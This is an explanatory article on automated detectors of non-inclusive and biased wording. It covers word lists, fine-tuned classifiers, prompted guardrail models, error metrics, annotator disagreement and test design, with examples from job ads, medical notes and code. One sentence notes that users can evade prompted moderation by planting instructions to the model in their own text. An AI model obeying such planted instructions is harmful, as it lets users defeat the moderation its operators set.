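# Using language models to flag non-inclusive or biased wording: how accurate they are and who bears the errors

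## What do these detectors look for, and how are their mistakes counted?

Non-inclusive language detectors automatically flag wording that may exclude, stereotype or demean a group of people. Employers and labour inspectors use them on job advertisements, medical researchers on patients' notes, software projects on code and documentation, and publishers on articles and posts. Some detectors check text against a list of words. Others use language models, which either learn from human-labelled examples or follow instructions in plain language. All of them flag some harmless text and miss some non-inclusive wording.

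Non-inclusive language is wording judged to exclude, stereotype or demean a group, whether or not the writer meant it to. People disagree about who should make that judgment. In job advertisements, the clearest cases name the group, as in a request for a male prison guard. In *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models*, Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues (2022) call this explicit discrimination. Words like "strong" and "caring" name no group and are generally legal, but each is associated with one gender and can affect who applies.

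In software, detectors usually look for technical terms. *From Codebases to LLMs* (Tan, Rahman and Tan, 2026) searched for words such as "whitelist" and "master/slave", which the Inclusive Naming Initiative asks programmers to replace. The Linux Foundation and several technology companies founded the initiative in 2020. In German, detectors can also look for a point of grammar. *INCLUSIFY* (Pomerenke, 2022) looks for the generic masculine, where "Lehrer", the masculine word for a teacher, stands for teachers of any gender.

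Biased wording, a neighbouring category, slants a description of people or events. Some researchers have collected examples of it from news reports, and others look for it in medical notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) distinguishes language that blames patients for their condition, language that casts doubt on what they report, and language that maligns their character. Whether a word is biased can depend on its context. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, asked clinicians to label extracts from hospital records. The clinicians marked "a difficult historian", said of a patient who gave a poor account of his illness, as stigmatising, but marked "a difficult extraction", said of a birth, as neutral.

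Neither category is the same as toxicity or hate speech, the subjects of most research on automatic moderation. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, since it targets people for protected characteristics, while toxicity covers rudeness in general (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). A courteous advertisement for "a young man" is non-inclusive without being toxic or hateful. "Shut up, you idiot" is toxic but excludes no group. A slur directed at a stranger is non-inclusive, toxic and hateful.

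Hate speech detectors and inclusive-language checkers share the same basic designs, so they probably fail in similar ways. But error rates measured on one don't carry over to the other, because a word like "whitelist" contains few of the signs of hostility that a hate speech detector is tuned to find.

### Word lists with context filters

The simplest detector is a list of terms. Dutch researchers and labour authorities have searched job advertisements with what Vethman and colleagues call a "forbidden list". Each entry is a pattern that also catches variants such as plurals, and each has exceptions. For example, "male" is not flagged in "male, female or applicants of any gender". Inspectors then read the flagged advertisements, because the list cannot distinguish a request for a male guard from a statement that the guard will work with male prisoners. It also flags "We are a young company",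 which describes the company rather than the applicant.

Landi and colleagues searched medical notes for 55 terms that earlier work had linked to negative or flattering descriptions of patients. Clinicians judged 54% of the matching passages to be neutral in maternity notes from one New York hospital system, and 60% in a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Many of the neutral passages came from templates, or described a procedure or a relative of the patient. If a detector had flagged every match on this list, more than half of its flags would have been wrong, even if flagging undue praise counted as correct.

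Most working tools therefore add a second stage that checks the words around each match. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) starts from a list of 251 terms, treats each match only as a candidate, then applies rules to classify how the clinical note uses the term. Yoast's writing and search-optimisation plug-in for websites flags "First World" as a label for a country but has a rule that exempts "First World War".

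NISCAN, the scanner that Tan and colleagues built for computer code, shows the whole procedure. Its list is the Inclusive Naming Initiative's own, with 28 terms in four tiers that run from "adopt immediately" to "no change". The scanner works in this order:

1. **Parse.** NISCAN breaks source code in ten programming languages into its grammatical parts and reads documentation and configuration files as plain text. It records where each term occurs: in an identifier (the name of a function, a variable or another element of the code), a comment, a filename and so on.
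2. **Match.** It splits compound names into words, so that "getWhitelistedIPs" becomes "get", "whitelisted" and "ips", and compares each with the list and its variants. Inside an identifier only a whole word counts, which keeps "manifest" from matching "man".
3. **Filter.** It drops matches inside words that the initiative has declared acceptable, such as "mastermind", and ignores files that do not reflect the project's own choices, among them licences, change logs and code copied from elsewhere.

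In etcd, a widely used data store, the scanner found "whitelist" in the identifier "HostWhitelist", in the comment that explains it and in a configuration setting. It reported the file, line and tier of each match. Across 461 repositories, it found 133,541 matches, 64% of them for "master".

Trained models can take over part of this work without replacing the list. INCLUSIFY, which Pomerenke developed during a project with a German federal institute, searches text for matches in a database of more than 7,000 phrases with inclusive alternatives. Pre-trained language models prepare the text for this search. After the text is split into sentences, a neural network reduces each word to its dictionary form, and a German version of BERT, an early language model from Google, identifies the grammatical relations between words. The tool also removes prefixes from compound nouns, so that "Sportlehrer"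 (sports teacher) matches the entry for "Lehrer". If the words and their grammatical relations match an entry, the tool flags the phrase and offers alternatives adjusted to the grammar of the sentence.

These models make the matching more flexible, but none has learned what exclusive language is. The database still determines which wording they flag. INCLUSIFY therefore flags every masculine form in its database, including those that refer only to men. Pomerenke's example is a sentence about citizens who may vote. Whether the masculine noun is a fault depends on whether women could vote in the place and period under discussion, which the sentence may not state.

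### Classifiers that learn from labelled examples

A fine-tuned classifier doesn't need a list of terms, though its developers often use one to collect examples. Vethman and colleagues took sentences containing potentially discriminating terms from Dutch job advertisements. Specialists from the labour authority, the employment insurance agency and the national human rights institute then labelled each sentence by whether the context made the term suspect.

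The next step turns the sentences into numbers. Older methods count words, which loses their order. BERT represents each word with numbers that depend on the words around it, so "male" in "male guard wanted" gets different numbers from "male" in "works with male prisoners". Training then adjusts the classifier until its output matches the specialists' labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier gives each new sentence a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the system chooses a threshold above which a sentence is flagged. Vethman and colleagues found that models of this kind could detect explicit gender discrimination with high precision and could help to find discriminating terms not yet on the list.

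Such a classifier infers a policy from what the flagged examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It never receives the policy itself. If the examples are lopsided, the inferred policy will be too. Changing the policy requires new labels and new training.

### Models that read a written policy

A prompted model receives a written rule and the text to judge. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing the policy in four parts. Instructions state the task and the form of the answer, such as a single 1 or 0. Definitions explain the key terms, criteria state what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples show both kinds of text. The guide advises against hedges such as "generally" and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words).

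For Dutch job advertisements, a policy written this way would define explicit discrimination as a direct reference to the candidate's demographic group. It would list a request for a male guard as a violation and a mention of male prisoners as safe. The model reads the policy and the advertisement, may write out its reasoning, and then gives the label. If the authority later decided that "young team" was also unacceptable, someone would add a line to the policy.

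Any general-purpose language model can do this, but guardrail models are trained specifically to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Many have a built-in policy, and they differ in what they return. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes four that platforms are now considering. Google's ShieldGemma computes the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a text violates the policy, and Chance and Chang count anything above 0.5 as a flag. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers about whether requests and responses are harmful, but doesn't name a category. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category and lets the user choose the threshold.

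These built-in policies are a poor fit for inclusive language. The nearest category in Llama Guard 3 is hate, which covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, and a polite request for a male guard hardly does that. Newer guardrail models accept a policy from the user. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, released in August 2026, that takes free-form rules, covers 12 languages, and can give its label directly or after a short chain of reasoning. The reasoning makes a verdict easier to inspect, but Singh and colleagues found it did not consistently improve the scores.

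OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that platforms therefore tend to use smaller, faster models for most screening and reserve large models for grey areas such as sarcasm. In that arrangement, the large model can't catch passages that the smaller models wrongly let through, because it never receives them.

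### The end of Perspective API

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for this kind of work was a trained classifier. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scored comments for toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. They also found 241 research papers that used or studied it.

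Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this sort has fallen.

Much of what researchers know about wrongful flags comes from Perspective, so the weaknesses of its score affect that evidence. Jigsaw normalised the score, which ran from 0 to 1, against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, a mixture unlike any real discussion, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of such comments were toxic. The score also did not measure how severe a comment was. Researchers chose their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many did not report them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning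 version numbers. When one team rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 of them changed from toxic to non-toxic. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the shutdown, although Hartmann and colleagues have saved the scores of 5.9 million text snippets.

Platforms are replacing it with prompted and guardrail models. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that this appeals to moderators because they can change the system by editing a sentence. But it argues that the method is too unstable to use alone, partly because users can evade it, for example by planting instructions to the model in their own text. Hartmann and colleagues object that although a policy in the prompt puts the definition in writing, it lets whoever writes the prompt choose that definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully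 than Jigsaw tracked its models.

### Counting the mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to all of these systems. Suppose that a detector reads 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are non-inclusive. It flags 90 of those 100, and it also flags 100 of the 900 harmless ones. Each sentence then has one of four outcomes:

| | Detector flags it | Detector leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-inclusive (100)** | 90 correct flags (true positives) | 10 misses (false negatives) |
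| **Harmless (900)** | 100 false flags (false positives) | 800 correct passes (true negatives) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | non-inclusive sentences ÷ all sentences | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | correct flags ÷ (correct flags + misses) | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Precision | correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags) | 90 ÷ 190 = 47% |
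| Specificity (true negative rate) | correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false flags) | 800 ÷ 900 = 89% |
| False positive rate | 1 − specificity | 100 ÷ 900 = 11% |
| Accuracy | (correct flags + correct passes) ÷ all sentences | 890 ÷ 1,000 = 89% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.62 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, even though three of these figures are close to 90%. This can happen because recall and specificity each use one row of the first table, while precision uses a column that combines both rows. Precision therefore depends on prevalence, or how common the target wording is, so a precision figure from a test set does not apply to text where that wording is rarer.

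Accuracy is the least useful measure on the list. A program that flagged nothing would score 90% on these sentences, one point better than the detector. Pomerenke left accuracy out of the INCLUSIFY benchmark because only a small share of the words in any text are exclusive. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, avoids this problem by ignoring sentences correctly left unflagged. But it gives precision and recall equal weight, and the people affected may care more about one than the other.

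All the figures in the table are for one threshold. If the operator raises it, the detector flags fewer sentences, recall falls or stays the same, and precision usually rises. AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen target passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 90,000 such pairs (100 × 900), and AUC is the share that the detector ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A high AUC shows that a good threshold may exist, but the operator may not be using it.

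On Pomerenke's benchmark of 400 German sentences, the 2022 version of INCLUSIFY found roughly nine in ten of the exclusive phrases (recall 0.89), and a little under one in five of its flags was false (precision 0.82). The sentences came from web pages in inclusive German, and Pomerenke rewrote the inclusive words as generic masculines and marked them. One person did all the labelling, so the scores measure agreement with that person's judgement. Switching off the step that strips prefixes raised precision and lowered recall, bringing both to about 0.84. Pomerenke thought precision was arguably more important than recall in this field, which would favour leaving the step off.

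NISCAN's precision looks even better, at 95.2%. Tan and colleagues checked 252 matches by hand and rejected 12, all from third-party files or outside documentation that the filter should have skipped. They therefore counted a flag as correct if it was a listed term in a project's own text. They did not assess whether anyone would object to "abort", which accounts for 18% of all matches. Recall can't be calculated from this sample because it contains only matches, not the terms NISCAN missed.

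F1 can be used to compare a trained detector with a prompted one on the same medical notes. Landi and colleagues fine-tuned GatorTron, a 345-million-parameter clinical language model from 2022, to classify passages as stigmatising, flattering or neutral. Its F1 averaged 0.96 across the three classes on maternity notes from the same hospital system as its training examples. Llama 3.3, a general model from 2024 that is about 200 times larger, scored 0.34 when the prompt contained only the task and the passage. Its score rose to 0.78 when the prompt also identified the keyword, and to 0.84 with optimised instructions and worked examples.

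On the Boston notes, which came from other specialties, GatorTron's score fell to 0.66 and Llama 3.3's to about 0.6, with overlapping margins of error. Fine-tuning helped mostly on the kind of note used in training. Much stronger general models have since replaced Llama 3.3, so the gap on that kind of note may be narrower today.

### Who meets each error first

A false flag at least interrupts the writer, who has to read the warning, see that it does not apply and move on. Yoast tries to soften this for words whose meaning depends on context. It gives "guru" an orange light, never a red one, and notes that the word is appropriate for a spiritual guide in the tradition it comes from. When an inspector reviews the flags before they reach the writer, false ones also take up the inspector's time. Vethman and colleagues point out that false alarms distract the Dutch authorities from the advertisements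 that do discriminate, so with a fixed number of staff, low precision also leads to misses.

When a detector misses biased wording, the harm falls on the reader or on the person the text describes. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) explains that gendered wording can dissuade people from applying for a job, so they lose the chance of getting it and the pay. In a medical note, the person harmed is the patient, whose next doctor may read that he is "noncompliant" before meeting him.

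False flags are also easier to notice than misses. A writer sees a false flag and can complain about it, but nobody is told about a miss, and an applicant who turns to another advertisement leaves no record. To count misses, someone has to read the text that the detector didn't flag. In the Dutch studies of age discrimination, a cautious term list found explicit cases in between 0.16% and 0.24% of all vacancies, but a manual check of 4,598 advertisements in 2019 suggested that there were probably 200% more. If so, the list was finding about one case in three.

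When developers leave a word off a list, they spare writers false alarms but let non-inclusive uses of it reach readers. Yoast regards "he" as non-inclusive when it refers to people in general, as in "Everyone has his own preferences". But most uses refer to a particular man, and the company found no simple rule to tell the two apart. It judged that constant warnings would annoy its users, so the plug-in does not flag the pronoun at all.

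## Who decides which wording is non-inclusive?

By choosing not to flag "he", Yoast decided a question of English usage for everyone who uses its plug-in. Every detector depends on decisions like this. Precision, recall and the other measures compare a detector's output with labels that people assigned, so a flag counted as false under the rule those people followed may be correct under a different rule.

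The precision that Tan and colleagues reported for NISCAN holds only for people who accept the Inclusive Naming Initiative's word list. A flag on "whitelist" would count as correct for a team that follows the initiative, but as an interruption for a team with no such rule. Standards bodies have also moved in different directions. The engineers' association IEEE approved a standard for inclusive terminology in June 2025, while NIST, the United States standards agency, withdrew its own guidance.

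### Groups that disagree about their own names

One way to choose a rule is to ask the people the words describe, but they often disagree too. Supporters of person-first language prefer "person with autism" because it doesn't define someone by a diagnosis. Supporters of identity-first language prefer "autistic person" because they regard autism as part of who they are, and they argue that separating the person from the autism implies that autism is bad.

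Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, asked 654 autistic adults to choose all the terms they would be happy to use. "Autistic person" was chosen by 79.5% and "person with autism" by 23.9%. Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands for the single label they liked best. The preference was nearly reversed, as 68.3% chose person-first terms and 22.7% chose identity-first terms. Among 286 parents of autistic children, 82.5% preferred person-first terms.

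Language, culture and recruitment may each explain some of this difference. Keating and colleagues advertised on social media and through autism charities, among other channels. The Dutch respondents belonged to a research register that many had joined years earlier. Buijsman and colleagues suspect that open recruitment attracts more activists, who tend to favour identity-first language.

Official guidance has changed as well. In 2010 the American Psychological Association recommended person-first language, arguing that the alternative turns a person into a condition. By 2020 it advised writers to consider the context, including what the people concerned prefer. A detector built on the older manual would flag "autistic person" as an error, though the newer manual gives no general reason to do so.

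Suppose an autistic blogger writes "As an autistic person, I dislike phone calls" in an editor that enforces person-first language. The tool flags the phrase and suggests "a person with autism". If it flags 100 such sentences, its precision on them will be 100% in a test based on the same rule and 0% in a test based on an identity-first rule. The blogger has to accept a description they may dislike or ignore a tool that marks their own description of themselves as a mistake. According to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, person-first language is so widespread in professional settings that many people are already corrected by others for how they talk about themselves.

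A tool could accept both forms, as Buijsman and colleagues advise autism researchers to do. It would then stop correcting how people describe themselves, but it would also fail to flag whichever form a reader finds offensive.

"Latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", raises a harder problem because the people who want the word are a minority within the group. *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noe-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports a November 2023 survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults. Only 47% had heard of the term, and 75% of those said that people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, up from 65% in 2019. Only 4%, or about 1.9 million people nationally, had used it to describe themselves, but the share was 13% among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents.

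Critics see "Latinx" as an imposition by English speakers that ignores the rules of Spanish. Supporters value it because it includes people whom "Latino" and "Latina" leave out. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them* reports on an October 2025 survey of 4,923 Hispanic adults, in which 54% preferred "Hispanic" as the term for the whole group and 30% preferred "Latino". "Latinx" and "Latine", a newer gender-neutral form, got 1% each. Among respondents with South American roots, however, 53% preferred "Latino".

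A detector that flags "Latino" as gendered and suggests "Latinx" would go against what most Latinos want. One that flags "Latinx" would follow the majority, but would correct many of the people the word was meant to include. In 2023, the governor of Arkansas in effect chose the second approach by banning "Latinx" from state documents.

### Do guidelines record harm or settle an argument?

Defenders of language guidelines say the guidelines reflect real effects on readers. The evidence for this is fairly good for the German generic masculine. Pomerenke cites a body of experiments in which people given the masculine form tended to think of men more than people given both the masculine and feminine forms did. This effect doesn't depend on what the writer meant.

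Opponents object that such guidelines take a side in an unsettled social question and present that side as correct usage. Traditional German grammar accepts the generic masculine. Some people who also want equal treatment would go further and drop the separate feminine forms, so that "Lehrer" (teacher) would no longer indicate gender. Many English-speaking communities have taken this approach, and East Germany did to some extent. A detector built on this approach would accept "Lehrer" and flag "Lehrerin", the feminine form that other guidelines require.

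German institutions that agree on the aim have chosen different spellings. In 2021 the Federal Institute for Materials Research recommended an asterisk, as in "Lehrer\*innen". The federal family ministry advised against special characters, and Bavaria's digital ministry used a dot. The institute could therefore accept a spelling that either ministry would reject. One browser extension, made for readers tired of inclusive language, finds inclusive forms and replaces them with the generic masculine. Its developers could report its precision and recall just as Pomerenke did for INCLUSIFY.

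The experiments support the claim that the generic masculine makes people think of men. They don't show whether writers should use an asterisk, a dot or two full nouns, or whether it is better to mention women more often or to stop marking gender. So style guides usually prescribe more than the evidence justifies.

The evidence that person-first language affects readers is weaker. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, asked 238 people aged 18 to 30 how important various traits were to someone's identity. Their answers were the same whether the description of the person was person-first or identity-first. The wording could still have other effects, and the study did not measure whether readers felt insulted. Critics also suspect that person-first language can itself mark a trait as something to be ashamed of. *Does attitude importance moderate the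 effects of person-first language?* cites research by Gernsbacher, who found that writers use person-first language more often for children with disabilities than for other children.

People's preferences about what they are called can still be a good reason to avoid a word, even without experimental evidence. But they support a default wording better than a universal rule, because marking the alternative as an error implies more agreement than the surveys show.

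### From a rule to a label

Once someone has chosen a rule, other people have to apply it to examples. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) describe this process in unusual detail in *AUTALIC*, for which they collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and labelled them for ableist language, meaning language that devalues disabled people or assumes they need fixing.

They took that definition from the Center for Disability Rights. They then trained nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, in the history of discrimination against autistic people and the case against treating autism as a deficit. They also gave the volunteers a glossary. These steps made the task clearer but ruled out some views from the start. Someone who regards autism mainly as a medical disorder would label many sentences differently.

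Three volunteers read each sentence, along with the sentences around it, and labeled it "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context". When the researchers calculated agreement, they merged "needs more context" with "not ableist", so they counted annotators who could not tell whether a sentence was ableist with those who had judged that it was not.

Finally, the researchers gave each sentence the label chosen by most of its three volunteer annotators. They labeled 242 sentences ableist, about 10% of the total. But the volunteers had chosen "ableist" 1,023 times, and the 242 sentences can account for at most 726 of those choices (242 × 3). Each of the remaining choices, at least 297, must have come from a lone annotator whom the other two outvoted. At least 297 sentences were therefore labeled harmless although one trained annotator called them ableist, which is more than the 242 labeled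 ableist. If a detector flags one of these outvoted sentences, the flag counts as false, even though a trained annotator agreed with it. Rizvi and colleagues also published the individual labels so that other researchers can recover the dissenting votes.

Some annotation labels also reflect a judgement about which error is worse. Many autistic people object to "functioning labels", which sort them by how well they cope. One disputed sentence used a functioning label, and nobody could tell whether its writer was autistic. The researchers classed sentences like this as not ableist, because flagging them could unfairly censor a self-diagnosed person seeking advice. Telling annotators more about the writer might help, but Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, warn that it can also trigger annotators' prejudices.

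### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when the target wording is rare. Suppose that Ana and Ben each read the same 100 sentences:

| | Ben flags it | Ben leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana flags it** | 4 | 6 |
| **Ana leaves it alone** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 sentences, which looks impressive. But each of them flags only 10% of the sentences, so they would often agree even if they flagged at random. Both would flag a sentence 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieve:

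κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If Ana and Ben had each flagged half of the sentences and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing how agreement can be high but kappa low when one label is much more common than the other.

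Real labels show the same pattern. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of about 24,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% got that label unanimously. So annotators disagreed about roughly three in four of the tweets that the majority called hate speech, which are the ones a detector was supposed to catch.

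*AUTALIC* reports an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.25, a measure of agreement among more than two annotators. NISCAN reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 between two of its authors on the 49 matches they both checked. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the tasks help to explain the gap. NISCAN checked whether a listed term appeared in a project's own text, while *AUTALIC* asked volunteers to judge attitudes towards autistic people. A narrow rule makes agreement easier, but high agreement doesn't show that the word list is a good one.

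Training can also raise agreement. The *AUTALIC* volunteers who finished soon after their orientation agreed more with the others than those who took longer. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that the orientation was important. The result may equally mean that the volunteers agreed partly because they had been taught the same thing, and agreed less as they forgot it.

### Whose judgement the labels contain

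Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. The best-known evidence is about toxicity and racism in the United States. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, then asked about their politics and beliefs. In the paper's second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

For racist posts about Black people, annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their identity did. In the larger group of annotators, those who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1). Those who thought hate speech more harmful rated them as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). Black annotators rated the posts as slightly more offensive on average than white annotators did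 (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

The pattern partly reversed for posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. In the second study, conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive and more racist, though the effects were much smaller. Black and white annotators' ratings did not differ significantly, contrary to what the researchers expected. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore change these labels less than choosing annotators with different beliefs.

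Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API. On the racist posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of the study a pilot. They asked people for their own opinions without giving them a definition to follow. A strict definition might reduce the variation in ratings, although Sap and colleagues note that earlier studies found dialect bias in some data sets labelled that way. The correlations may not hold for gendered job advertisements or medical notes, where the disputes are different.

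A newer study, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), used *AUTALIC* labels that give more weight to annotators who are autistic or hold accepting attitudes towards autism. Two autistic adults also labelled 100 of the sentences independently and disagreed on 52, so giving autistic people more say changes whose opinion prevails but still leaves disagreements among them to resolve. The two agreed on labels after discussion, and in a close comparison of 15 sentences these labels systematically contradicted those from language models. The ten models tested had at most 20 billion parameters and included Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard, so larger current models might do better.

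Another method lets the operator choose a "jury" of annotators, and a model then predicts their opinions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that content moderators who tried this picked a more diverse group than the original annotators. Their juries reached a different decision about the toxicity of the same comments 14% of the time. All of these differences would count as mistakes under the original labels.

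### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement among readers also limits how accurate any detector can be. If 60% of readers consider a comment toxic and 40% don't, a detector disagrees with 40% of them if it flags the comment and 60% if it doesn't. Its highest possible accuracy, measured against individual opinions, is the share of readers in the majority, averaged across all comments. Labeling comments by majority vote hides this limit because it treats the opinion of 60% of readers as unanimous.

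Gordon and colleagues estimated the limit for toxicity using 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had collected, most with between four and ten ratings. Some disagreement is carelessness, so they first used about 100,000 cases in which someone had rated the same comment more than once to estimate how often a rating differs from that person's usual one. For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, they estimated that 54% of the ratings were stable opinions that it was toxic, 28% were stable opinions that it was not, and 18% were noise. They then dropped the noise and scored each verdict against the stable opinions.

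They did this for an imaginary detector that always predicts the majority label, and for a neural network of a type popular in Jigsaw's public competition:

| Detector and measure | Against majority labels | Against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect majority predictor: AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Perfect majority predictor: precision | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Perfect majority predictor: recall | 1.00 | 0.49 |
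| Neural network: AUC | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Neural network: precision | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neural network: recall | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Even the perfect predictor misses half of the judgments that a comment is toxic, because so many of them come from annotators who were outvoted. The network's AUC is almost as high as the perfect predictor's, but its precision is far lower. A better model could therefore make fewer false flags, but it could not satisfy everyone when people disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

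The exact ceiling is uncertain. Another method of estimating the noise gave the perfect predictor an AUC of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62. But the same correction barely affected a task with clear answers, deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, where a perfect majority predictor still scored 99.7% accuracy. The limit comes from the annotators, so newer language models don't remove it.

How much public disagreement matters depends on what a detector is for. It matters little to a Dutch labour inspector enforcing the law, who needs to know whether flags match the specialists' reading of that law. A news site that removes comments because "readers" find them toxic is making a claim about opinion, and should say how many readers agree.

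## How are detectors tested, and what can the tests hide?

Even when everyone accepts the labels, several of the tester's choices can each make a detector look better or worse than it is. The tester selects the texts, decides which of the two answers to call positive, picks a summary score and may run each question only once.

### A test with no harmless text

Jacas, Winchester and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms*, gave eight language models 64 terms that earlier research had classed as harmful, each with an example of its use. The terms included "master/slave", "blacklist", "sanity check" and "average user". The chatbots had to identify any harmful or non-inclusive language in the text, while smaller models such as BERT scored each term as "harmful" or "non-harmful".

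Gemini 2.0 Flash found the most terms, 44 of the 64. Gemini 1.5 Flash found 42, BERT 39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37, and GPT-4 found 35 on its first attempt. BART found 20 and RoBERTa 11, and T5 gave no usable answers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

Jacas and colleagues call these results accuracy, but the figures are recall (69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash) because every term on the list was harmful. Without harmless terms, nobody can calculate specificity or precision from this test, and a program that answered "harmful" every time would have scored 64 out of 64.

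BERT's result is especially hard to interpret. Many of its scores were close to 0.5, so it barely favoured one answer over the other. Tossing a coin for each term would find 39 or more about one time in 20. Adding 64 harmless terms to the test would have shown whether BERT could distinguish the two kinds or just leaned slightly towards "harmful".

A test that uses only harmful texts can't show how often a detector flags harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a larger study of content moderation, tested small open models on about 1,400 English texts from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, each flagged 92% of the harmful texts, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless texts and Llama flagged 85%. A third model, OLMo 2 7B, flagged only 10% of the harmless texts but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

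These texts covered violence, immoral acts and attempts to trick chatbots as well as remarks about groups, so the percentages don't apply to job advertisements or code. The problem with the test still applies there, because it comes from the arithmetic.

The harmless texts also have to be difficult to classify. "Lunch is at noon" would show very little in a test of computing terms, because even a crude word list would not flag it. Hard negatives, which are harmless passages that closely resemble the target wording, are more useful. For "grandfathered", which software teams use for customers who keep their old terms, a hard negative might be "My grandfather wrote this program". For "black hat", meaning a malicious hacker, it might be a lost-property notice about a black hat.

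### Which answer counts as positive?

Recall, precision and F1 all depend on which answer the tester calls positive. In one study of Italian job advertisements, a positive result means that the detector has found no non-inclusive language. A reader would expect the reverse, because a positive result in medicine usually means that the test has found the disease.

Italian job titles often have a gender, as with "infermiere" (a male nurse), but some, such as "insegnante" (teacher), can refer to any gender. *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could label text from job advertisements as inclusive or non-inclusive. Without extra training, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, had a recall of 1.000 and a specificity of 0.023 on real text, which means it gave nearly all the text the same label.

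Mohammadi and colleagues describe the true positives as "inclusive labels", which would mean that this model correctly labelled every inclusive text but also labelled almost every non-inclusive one as inclusive. If positive instead means non-inclusive, the model flagged every non-inclusive text and nearly every inclusive one.

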